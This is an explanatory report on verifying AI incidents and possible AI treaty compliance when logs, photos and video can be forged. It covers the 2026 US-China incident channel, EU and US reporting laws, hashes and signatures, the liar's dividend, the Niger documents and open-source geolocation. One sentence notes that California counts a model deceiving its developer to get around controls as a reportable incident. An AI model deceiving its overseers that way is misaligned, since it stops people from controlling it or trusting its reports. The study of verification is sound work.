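# Verifying AI incidents and treaty compliance when digital evidence can be forged

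## Who has to be convinced, and of what

In arms control, verification means checking whether a state keeps to what it has agreed. For nuclear and chemical weapons, inspectors count warheads, seal containers and take samples, while satellites monitor some of what inspectors cannot reach. Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day come under similar agreements, and governments already have reason to suspect one another of causing harm through AI systems. In both cases, much of the evidence will be logs, documents, photographs and video, all of which AI tools can now fabricate cheaply. A government that receives such evidence must work out both whether it is genuine and what it means, and so must everyone that government hopes to persuade.

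### An event and a rule

Checking that an event took place and checking that a state obeys a rule are different jobs, with different people holding the evidence.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm, or acted outside its permitted bounds. Verifying one means establishing both that the event happened and that an AI system caused it. Suppose the computers of several hospitals fail, and their government blames an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) on servers abroad. The hospitals have the damaged machines and their own network logs, and telecoms companies may have kept records of the traffic. But the host, meaning the state or company whose facility, system or records others want to check, has the agent's instructions, outputs and list of actions. The victim can therefore prove the damage much more easily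 than its cause. An AI agent using a stolen password may leave the same traces in a hospital's logs as a human intruder would.

In the spring of 2026, the United States held almost all the evidence about one near miss. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN story based on four sources. An intelligence analyst in US special operations used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding force had assembled when a senior analyst reread the report and found it was wrong. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have seen little more than armed men on a Chinese ship. An American statement that a machine had made a mistake would have been true, but Beijing would have had no way to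 distinguish it from an excuse, because the only records of the chatbot's role were in American files.

A compliance check usually has no victim to start from. The claim being checked is often negative, for instance that nobody in a country has trained a model above an agreed size. A verifier (the state, international body or outside investigator that does the checking) may inspect 99 of a host's 100 data centres, find nothing, and still know nothing about the hundredth. Outsiders can see buildings, power lines and some shipments of chips. The host controls nearly all the other evidence, and a cheating host has a strong motive to falsify it. An honest host has difficulties too. It has secrets unrelated to the agreement, such as customers' data and the weights of its models (the numbers that training produces and that define the model). Its genuine records may also fail to persuade anybody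 if records are easy to forge.

The proof required depends on the audience. A rival state has intelligence services and may be convinced by an intercepted message that it would never publish, but it is also the audience least likely to trust anything the host supplies. Some members of an international body have no satellites of their own and may distrust the members that do. A court asks who handled each piece of evidence and lets the accused challenge it. The public sees whatever circulates, including fakes, and can examine almost none of it. Persuading a wider audience generally means revealing more secrets. When the United States showed the UN Security Council its aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, it also gave Moscow some idea of how good its cameras were.

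After an AI incident, all four audiences may matter at once. For a treaty rule, the rival state matters most, because its own restraint depends on whether it believes the rule is being followed.

### The US-China incident channel

The two leading AI powers have begun with talks, a much smaller step than verification. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026),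 and the American side kept export controls on chips out of the talks.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Xi's visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement. But late on 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both the American and Chinese wordings, which match closely except that Beijing kept the term "AI".

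The published terms leave out most of what a user of the channel would need. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not establish what notice either side would owe the other. By 17 November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Huxiu identifies an underlying dispute over who decides that a threat is serious. China wants reciprocity and does not want one side to set the threshold alone. Companies run most of the advanced models, yet Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, found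 no role for the private sector in the plan.

The announced wording also has no provision for evidence, such as a duty to preserve logs, hand anything over or admit anyone to a site. An alert sent through the channel is a claim by an interested party. If Washington tells Beijing that an American model has accidentally broken into a Chinese network, Beijing has to judge the claim from whatever its own engineers can find. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side may read a technical failure as an attack.

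That limit is hardly a reason to do without the channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism needs no prior strategic trust, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. He said that named contacts and an agreed classification of incidents would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. A government that lies in a quick message also risks being caught when the message is checked against later findings. However, the channel works only if somebody answers. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

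The talks since September have added little that an inspector could use. A week before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods of testing advanced models and a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 20 November Bessent said on television that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same article puts the leaders' next meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government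 has explained how the agreement would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a regular exchange of information on assessing and reducing risk, and waiting until some trust has returned before adding red lines and restrictions on release. The American government may not want to go beyond exchanging information. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan).

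### Duties to report incidents

Domestic law is more definite. Four instruments matter most, two of them European and two American.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. A separate duty in Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission published a voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice in July 2025 that sets out how developers can meet that duty. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier" models, which both laws define chiefly as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

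| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the report must contain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No fixed list of exhibits; the first report may be incomplete | Depends on high-risk rules that EU negotiators agreed to delay |
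| EU code of practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days by type of harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Chain of events, model involved, material linking model to harm, root cause | Open to signature; Article 55 has applied since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why the incident qualifies, short plain description, whether internal use was involved | In force since 1 January 2026 |
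| New York RAISE Act | State authorities | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Date, why the incident qualifies, short plain description | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers only systems the act classes as high-risk, was to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to put off most of the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until 2 August 2028.

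These reports are weak evidence because none of the four instruments requires them to include original logs, let alone logs protected against tampering. A California developer can meet the requirement with a date and a few paragraphs, and the state may have no independent way to tell whether the account is honest. California also counts an event that only the developer is likely to see, in which a model deceives the developer to get around controls, other than in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

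European law does more to preserve evidence for a later investigation. After a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. Providers of high-risk systems must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and signatories of the code promise to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. But all of these records are meant for domestic regulators. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a report that fully satisfied state officials would do nothing to convince a foreign court or the Chinese government.

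### Rules that nobody yet verifies

No AI treaty with a verification system is in force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, relies on governments' own reports to a conference of the parties and provides for no inspectors.

Most proposals for something stronger are of three kinds. Limits on training would cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid some kinds of training. Checking them means accounting for how large numbers of chips have been used. Tests before release would require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the verifier must know that the test was sound and that the model on sale is the one that was tested. Limits on weapons would require a human decision before the use of force, or prohibit certain autonomous weapons. These limits may be the hardest to check, since a software update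 can turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one without any visible change.

Each of these has to be turned into a specific claim before anyone can verify it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, ask how to do this for the aims of AI governance. They discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and concede that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The Shenzhen understanding is still far from verifiable, because "humans should be involved" gives an inspector nothing to look for. A rule that no launch order may leave a given system without a code from a named officer would at least specify a record to inspect, though that record might be false.

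### What a hash and a signature prove

Two basic tools of cryptography deal with part of that worry. The first is a hash, a short digital fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file of any length. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Changing a single letter scrambles the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first.

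Suppose an AI company keeps a log of what its agent did, and on 1 March sends a foreign regulator the hash of that log but not the log. In June, after an accusation, it hands over the file. The regulator recalculates the hash. If the two strings match, the file has integrity, which is to say that nobody has altered it since 1 March. Until June the company has given away almost nothing. (If the file were as short as "yes" or "no", the regulator could hash both words and see which one fitted, so the company would add a long random number first.)

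The match does not prove that the log is true. The company could have written a false log in February and hashed it, or kept two logs and hashed the more flattering one. The match is also weak evidence for anyone other than the regulator, because a third party has to trust the regulator about which string arrived in March.

A digital signature helps with the last problem. The company holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the secret key and the file to calculate a code, the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the code belongs to this file and this key. The regulator can then show the signed log to a court or another government, and the company cannot easily disown it without claiming that someone stole the key. The signature does not reliably date the file, since a company can put a March date on a file and sign it in June. If the company signs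 the file's hash and submits it to the regulator on 1 March, the regulator can show both who vouched for the file and that it existed by that day, at least to those who trust the regulator's record of the date.

The same method would work for a rule on testing. An examiner records the hash of a model's weights at the test and compares it with the hash of the weights in use after release, provided someone other than the host calculates the second hash. But a log's hash will match and its signature will be valid even if an operator typed that the agent stopped at 14:02 when it ran until 15:30.

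## What forgery does to evidence

The stopping time in that log is false, even though nobody altered the file. Describing such a case requires four terms that people often treat as synonyms.

An item is authentic if it is what somebody says it is, from the source and time claimed. It has integrity, as the hashed log did, if nobody has altered it since a stated moment. Its provenance is the record of where it came from and what people have done to it since. Truth applies to the claim that somebody uses the item to support, which is true if things happened as stated.

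The war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran produced examples of almost every combination. One popular clip supposedly showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh, but according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, it showed an earlier car accident in the same city. The recording was genuine and the caption was false, so a forensic test of the file would not have found any tampering.

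Like the false log, a video can be fabricated from the start and then preserved unaltered. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, points out that a wholly AI-generated file may also have an orderly record of uploading and storage. Provenance can therefore mislead too. News organisations published AI-generated pictures of Iran that had reached them through an agency called SalamPix, with credits, dates and captions like those of any other agency photograph. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, include their own employer, the broadcaster DW, among the organisations deceived.

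Forged evidence may also concern something that really happened. After a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 168 people, Iran's embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Google's detection tool showed that Google's own AI had made the picture. Iran International reported that an internal US military review found American forces were probably responsible for the strike. Exposing the picture as fake did not show whether the school had been hit or who had hit it. The same could easily happen after an AI incident. A hospital that is sure an AI agent wrecked its computers, but cannot prove it, has a motive to forge the missing log.

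### What forgers want

Some forgers want to frame the innocent. In the summer of 2025, a disinformation campaign accused France of dumping nuclear waste in Armenia. DFRLab's *How a forged France 24 report fueled a radioactive lie* (2025) describes the forged news report at the centre of the campaign and the network of fake accounts that spread it. Similarly, a forger might fabricate server logs that appear to trace an attack to a rival's AI agent.

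Other forgers want to clear the guilty. This is usually harder because the forgery must survive comparison with the accuser's evidence. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) call it a high-risk strategy in *Deep Fakes*, but less risky where nobody else has the technical skill to expose the fraud. A host under an AI treaty would be unusually well placed to try it, since often no one else has a copy of its records.

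The third aim is to have true evidence dismissed. Chesney and Citron call the gain from this the "liar's dividend". Once people know that video can be faked convincingly, someone caught on a genuine video can claim it is fake and hope for the benefit of the doubt. This excuse becomes more plausible as the public learns more about deepfakes.

A liar can dismiss real evidence as fake without forging anything, but a forgery helps. In early 2026, an AI-generated image of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue spread widely. Supporters of the Iranian government then used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue, according to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026). France 24 confirmed the real scene from several videos, some shot in the same courtyard.

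Experiments suggest that the liar's dividend exists, at least among voters. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments run in 2021 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving a former politician, then saw either no response or an invented one, such as a statement that the story was fake. When participants read about the scandal, the false denial raised support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, it cut the share of people opposed to the politician from 44% to about a third. When they watched the scandal on video, the denial did not work in three of four comparisons.

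Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought the good news about video was premature. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany genuine clips of American state politicians slurring their words, followed by either an invented apology for being drunk at work or an invented claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored just over 4 after the deepfake claim and about 3 after the apology. But the apology was itself damaging, and viewers' belief that the video had been manipulated accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference. The study therefore shows that politicians were rated higher after falsely claiming a deepfake than after apologizing, but it gives much weaker evidence that the claim made viewers doubt the video.

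Neither team tested diplomats, judges or inspectors, and video generators have improved a great deal since. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reported that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones. The result on text may matter more for AI incidents, since most of the evidence will be logs and documents.

### The Niloofar Square photographs

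On 1 March 2026 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the scene for the Student News Network, an outlet affiliated with the Iranian state. The Parspix/ABACA wire service distributed the pictures, and papers including The Telegraph and The Guardian ran them. Soon afterwards an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted "heatmap overlays" of the pictures, along with output from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and said the photographs were "very likely all AI-generated images".

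A forensic heatmap colours the parts of a picture where software has found irregularities. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) showed the heatmaps they were examining to two specialists. Nikos Sarris, a researcher at the MeVer group, said that the coloured patches marked nothing meaningful, and that detectors of AI images typically judge a picture as a whole. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of content, noticed that the legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense, and concluded that AI had probably generated the heatmaps.

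Kouchari replied on 2 March by posting his original and edited versions side by side. The same young man, elderly man and girl in pyjamas appear in identical positions in both, but the original is flatly lit and the edited version heavily processed. So the pictures were authentic, although the edited files lacked integrity because they had been altered since the camera recorded them. Such editing sometimes uses AI filters, which can confuse automated detectors. Kouchari wrote that even the raw photographs and "hundreds of other proofs" would not satisfy the accusers. He later deleted the post, which had received 615 likes.

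There was better evidence than his word. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same place seconds later from a different position, with different victims in the frame. Anyone faking both sets of images would have had to make the surroundings match from two angles.

anlen and Alimardani call this independent corroboration, which is slightly generous. The two photographers had separate cameras, but their pictures went out through the same wire service, and fake SalamPix images that DW examined also carried ABACA's credit. A careful sceptic might have asked for a third source with no link to the agency, such as a resident's phone video. The Iranian authorities had made that difficult by cutting internet connections to about 1% of normal. Still, this is a doubt about the supplier, and the heatmaps added nothing to it. They spread because many people already distrusted Iranian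 state media.

A week later, The New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be supreme leader. An X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said the picture was "manufactured" and posted forensic analyses as proof. The tools were real this time, but Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, noticed that the institute had run at least some of them on a screenshot of an Instagram post that included the app's buttons. Screenshots add their own compression patterns, so the results were useless. The first post drew more than 600,000 views, and many Iranians abroad had accepted the accusation by the time the institute deleted it.

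Such an accusation takes minutes to make, but answering it may require the original file, the device, the platform's records and an expert. Dashti proposes that a court should examine an item more closely only when the objector gives a reason specific to that item, not just that anything can be faked. This rule would screen out generic objections, but it would not have screened out the heatmaps, which looked very specific until someone who understood them checked.

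### The Niger uranium documents

Forgers did considerable damage before they had any help from AI. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush said that Saddam Hussein had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. The material behind the allegation included about a dozen pages of forged letters and agreements in which Niger appeared to promise Iraq uranium. The Independent reported a claim from Western intelligence that an underpaid African diplomat had sold the papers to Italy's intelligence service for a few thousand dollars.

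The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had inspectors in Iraq at the time, asked Washington for the documents and received them in February. Jacques Baute, the French scientist who led its Iraq team, recalled in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that once he had a couple of hours with them, "it was obvious that these documents were wrong". Louis Charbonneau, who reported on the inspections, wrote in BusinessLIVE (2023) that Baute had needed only a few Google searches to establish this.

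The papers contradicted the public record. A letter dated 10 October 2000 bore the signature of a foreign minister who had been out of office since 1989 (Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*). Another paper referred to Niger's constitution of 1965, although the country had adopted a new one in 1999. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, told the UN Security Council that the agency had also obtained real correspondence from Niger's government and compared its form, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers (CNN's *Transcript of ElBaradei's U.N. presentation* (2003)). The IAEA put the allegation to the governments of Iraq and Niger, and both denied it.

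Inspectors questioned Wissam al-Zahawie, the Iraqi diplomat whose name was on one letter. He had visited Niger in February 1999, so whoever made the papers had attached an invented sale to a real trip. He told Time that five inspectors interviewed him for 90 minutes and asked who had kept his embassy's seal. They would not show him the letter, but he was sure he had never written it.

On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic". He called the specific allegations unfounded but promised to follow up any further evidence, since a forged contract does not rule out a real one. An internal CIA memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), accepted his conclusion four days later, but the invasion still began on 20 March. The memo also noted that the United States had expressed concern about the documents when it handed them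 over.

The forensic work was quick and nobody serious disputed it, but it came too late to have much effect. The claim had already appeared in a presidential speech, and the case for war did not rest on it alone. The US government's WMD Commission (2005) found that CIA analysts still believed in January that Iraq was probably seeking African uranium, although some had growing concerns about the reporting. Baute was most troubled that the papers had passed through many hands in national agencies before reaching him. He blamed analysts who shape their work to please their superiors, who at the time wanted proof of a revived nuclear programme. The IAEA had acted honestly, but Baute's interviewer, a former colleague, said that the affair had revived member states' suspicion of the agency's use of intelligence.

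### What a forger would still get wrong

A forger using one of today's AI models would name the right minister. The model could check every name, date and legal reference against public sources, roughly as Baute did, and could write decent official French. With a few genuine letters to copy, the forger could also reproduce letterheads and signatures with little difficulty.

These checks were never very reliable, because real documents also contain mistakes and odd phrases, so losing them matters less than it might seem. In 2015 the Associated Press (AP) published a leaked draft agreement on inspecting Parchin, an Iranian military site. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, found 13 places where the draft's wording or procedures did not fit the IAEA's practice, and he suspected it was fake. Yet two officials told the AP that the draft matched the final text, according to HuffPost's *Former Nuclear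 Safeguards Official Says Parchin Document Looks Fake*.

Comparing the documents with Niger's own files would be a tougher test. If a ministry numbers its letters in a register, a forger who has never seen the register must guess a number, and the real entry under that number will be for a different letter, but a forger who has broken into the ministry's computers doesn't have to guess. Chesney and Citron describe how Russian operatives mixed altered papers with genuine stolen ones in the 2017 attack on Emmanuel Macron's campaign.

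Iraq's and Niger's denials carried little weight in 2003 and would carry little now, because both governments would also have denied a real uranium deal.

All of Niger's uranium came from two mines controlled by a French consortium, which monitored it from the pit to the ship. The US Senate's intelligence committee judged that arranging a special shipment to a pariah state would be "difficult, if not impossible". Even a better forgery could not have moved 500 tons of uranium, so checking for delivery is the test that is hardest to defeat. But that test could not show whether the agreement described in the papers existed, because an agreement that nobody had yet carried out would not change the mines' accounts.

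Baute's own answer was to compare new reports with what he called the coherent picture. His team had spent years in Iraq and knew its nuclear programme well, at least up to 1998, so it could quickly tell whether a report repeated old information or contradicted everything else. When something new contradicted the picture, the team investigated further. No forger can study the whole picture, because much of it is in inspectors' notebooks.

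### How much one item is worth

The effect of forgery on a single piece of evidence can be put in numbers. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To use it, turn the starting probability into odds and multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose one state accuses another of letting an autonomous drone fire on a fishing boat without orders. Before seeing any footage, a third government thinks there is a 5% chance that the accusation is true. It also thinks convincing footage would turn up after 80% of such attacks. The more often false accusations come with equally convincing footage, the less the footage should raise the government's estimate. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical accusations of this kind, 50 of them true. All figures are invented for illustration.

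| False accusations that come with such footage | True cases with footage | False cases with footage | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true, given footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 80 | 81% |
| 10% | 40 | 95 | 8 | 30% |
| 40% | 40 | 380 | 2 | 10% |
| 80% | 40 | 760 | 1 | 5% |

In the first row, the footage makes an attack almost certain. In the third, it doubles a small probability, and in the last it changes nothing. Real attacks are equally well filmed in every row, and only the forgery differs. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about AI-generated results in science, makes the same general point that a convincing appearance is evidence only as long as it correlates with truth.

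The conclusion also depends on how likely a government thought the accusation was beforehand. An ally of the accused state that began at 1% would reach only 45% after seeing footage with a likelihood ratio of 80. Two governments can therefore assign the same ratio to a video and still disagree about what happened.

We can treat a bare denial the same way. Guilty and innocent people are both likely to call a damaging video fake, so a denial should hardly change anyone's mind, though the experiments on the liar's dividend suggest that it often does.

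### Does cheap forgery make digital evidence worthless?

The pessimistic argument is roughly that digital evidence persuades because it looks real, and anyone can now make fakes that people cannot tell from the real thing. On this view, a file is as likely to turn up when a claim is false as when it is true, so it should count for nothing.

Fakes are mostly easy to make. Five days into the Iran war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict. But it is much easier to make a convincing picture of some explosion than a picture of a particular street that matches another photographer's picture of it, or a letter that fits a register the forger has never seen.

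*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people did only slightly better than guessing at telling AI-generated images from real ones. Software does better in some conditions, but it also flags some real images as fake. It would be unwise for a treaty to rely on people spotting fakes by eye.

The argument is wrong about where evidence gets its weight. Some of that weight always came from how an item looked, and that part is largely gone. The rest comes from who produced the item, when, and whether it agrees with things a forger could not control. For example, Vakili's pictures supported Kouchari's because of where Vakili was standing.

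Footage can still be useful evidence even when fakes are easy to make. The likelihood ratio would fall to 1 only if false accusations came with equally good fakes as often as true ones come with genuine footage. Many false accusers will not bother to make a fake, will fear being caught, or will make one that fails when somebody compares it with the place it supposedly shows. How often they succeed depends on how they behave, and will differ between an anonymous account on X and a government that expects to negotiate again next year.

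The pessimists are close to right in one case, when the evidence is a single file, supplied by a party with a strong interest in the outcome, about something that left no trace anyone else can examine. A host's own log of what its AI system did on its servers often fits this description.

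## Checking footage and images against other sources

Footage of a public event is usually easier to check than a company's private log, because other people, and sometimes satellites, may have recorded the same event. Open-source investigators work from material that anyone can look up or buy, such as social media posts, maps, weather records and commercial satellite pictures. Journalists and human rights groups developed most of these investigators' methods. A government with no spy satellites could use the same methods to check another government's allegations.

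### From the first copy to the second witness

When a clip appears online that supposedly shows a missile strike from the night before, an investigator normally starts by looking for the earliest copy. Search tools such as TinEye compare a picture, or a still from a video, with pictures already on the web. In the first days of the 2026 Iran war, a commentator posted a video of a burning building and called it the CIA's headquarters in Dubai. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, traced it to a 2015 residential fire in Sharjah, the city next door. A video of "strikes on Tehran" in June 2025 had already been online for eight months, according to *Israel–Iran*, a briefing by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR).

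An earlier copy proves the caption wrong. Finding no earlier copy proves very little, since a clip that somebody generated this morning won't have one either. The search is still useful because the first upload is usually the sharpest version and may lead to whoever filmed it, who can supply the original file. (The Berkeley Protocol, a UN-backed guide to digital investigations, has rules for preserving such material.)

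The next step is geolocation, which means working out where the camera stood. The investigator compares skylines, road layouts and buildings with maps, street photographs and satellite images. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes how two journalists at the European Broadcasting Union's verification network mapped the nuclear sites under attack during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran by matching Israeli military video with Google Earth and commercial satellite pictures. A good match rules out footage from another city and shows that the scene has the layout of a real place, but a forger with photographs of that place could copy the layout.

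Shadows help with the date. On level ground,

tan(angle of the sun above the horizon) = height of an object ÷ length of its shadow

At midday in Tehran in mid-June, the sun stands about 78° above the horizon, and a four-metre lamp post casts a shadow less than a metre long. In mid-December the sun reaches only 31°, and the shadow is about 6.7 metres long. A midday video from Tehran with long shadows therefore cannot have been filmed in June. Once the investigator knows the place, the direction of the shadows also gives the time of day. But the sun takes almost the same path over Tehran on 1 May and 12 August every year, so shadows rarely establish the date on their own. Weather reports, foliage and shop signs can help narrow down the date.

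These checks show whether a picture is consistent with a date, but an edited picture can pass them because it may keep the shadows of the original. Three staff members of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, tested this for the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*. They took a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025, used AI to make the building look intact, and added a time stamp from that October. Google's chatbot Gemini assessed the shadows and street activity as consistent with the stamped time of 10:45. Anyone from Kut would have noticed the error at once, but Gemini's answers mentioned the fire only when the testers asked whether the building still looked like that.

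The last step is to compare the clip with other records of the same event. Satellite images from before and after may show when a roof disappeared, and a second person's video should show the same smoke from another side, as the second photographer's pictures did at Niloofar Square. This step usually adds the most because it brings in evidence the maker of the clip did not supply.

### The Borhan Street video

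On 15 June 2025, Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street, in the Tajrish neighbourhood of Tehran. It showed a bombed six-storey apartment building, damaged cars and burst water pipes. Somebody had filmed a screen playing CCTV footage, and the file had no metadata, the time and device details that a camera normally stores. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened or that it had killed civilians.

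Experts disagreed about whether the video was fake. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, report that some of the detection tools used by WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force found evidence of generative AI. The force's specialists pointed to blurring around parts of the frame, which could mean somebody had painted over them, and to the odd way the blast seemed to affect motorcycles and people crossing the road. Hany Farid, a professor who specialises in image forensics, and BBC Verify found no conclusive signs of fakery. Other investigators had matched the buildings, and one had pinpointed the coordinates of two strikes.

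WITNESS staff wrote for the Reuters Institute that locating a video supports the claim that an event took place there, but does not authenticate the footage. The Borhan Street coordinates could be correct even if the explosion in the video was fabricated.

A second clip from the same war shows why a fake video of a real strike matters. On 23 June Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and its foreign minister posted footage of the entrance gates being blown apart. Alimardani and Gregory judge that the clip was probably made with AI, partly because it contained still images of the gates from an article published in 2021. The clip depicted a real attack in the right place, and well-known news organisations shared it. But it showed a clean, precise strike, whereas the real bombs killed prisoners as well as residents and commuters near the prison. Viewers who trusted the footage because the event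 was real would have been misled about who was hurt.

Today's tools make it easy to forge a video that begins with a real scene. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a test in which video generators were given the first frame of a real video and generated the rest. Such a clip may well pass geolocation because the landmarks in its opening frame are real. The detectors in the study could not reliably catch these videos.

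### When several sources are really one

Two pieces of evidence are independent if an error or forgery in one gives no reason to expect the same in the other. More exactly, seeing one should not change the probability of seeing the other, whether we assume the claim is true or false. We can multiply their likelihood ratios only if this condition holds.

If three videos of an alleged drone attack each have a likelihood ratio of 5 and are independent, their combined ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. A government that initially put the probability of the attack at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) would then put it at about 87% (odds of 125 to 19). But if the videos are either all real or all made by one forger, the second and third add nothing, so the ratio stays at 5 and the probability rises only to about 21% (odds of 5 to 19).

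Usually an investigator only suspects that the videos share a source. To see how much that matters, suppose that all three videos are certain to appear if the attack happened, and that each has a one-in-five chance of appearing if it did not. If there was no attack, three independent fakes would all appear 0.8% of the time, but a single forger would produce all three 20% of the time. The middle rows of the table mix these two possibilities.

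| Chance, if the claim is false, that one forger controls all three | False cases in which all three appear | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 125 | 87% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 37 | 66% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 9.6 | 34% |
| 100% | 20% | 5 | 21% |

Even a 10% suspicion that one forger made all three videos greatly weakens the evidence. Finding a fourth video of the same kind would raise the probability from 66% to only about 71%, because the same forger could have made that one too. Ruling out a single forger would raise it to 87%. Tracing where the existing videos came from is therefore often a better use of time than looking for more.

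The number of outlets that publish a picture is a poor guide to whether it is authentic. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral* reports that the suspect SalamPix photographs of Iran reached Der Spiegel, Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and the broadcaster WDR, among others. The pictures had entered German databases through one French agency, so the outlets were effectively a single source. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them.

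### Detectors and watermarks

AI-image and video detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave behind, for instance in fine texture or in the motion between frames. They often do well on clean files in a laboratory, but most clips that reach an investigator have been compressed several times by social networks, and compression can weaken these traces.

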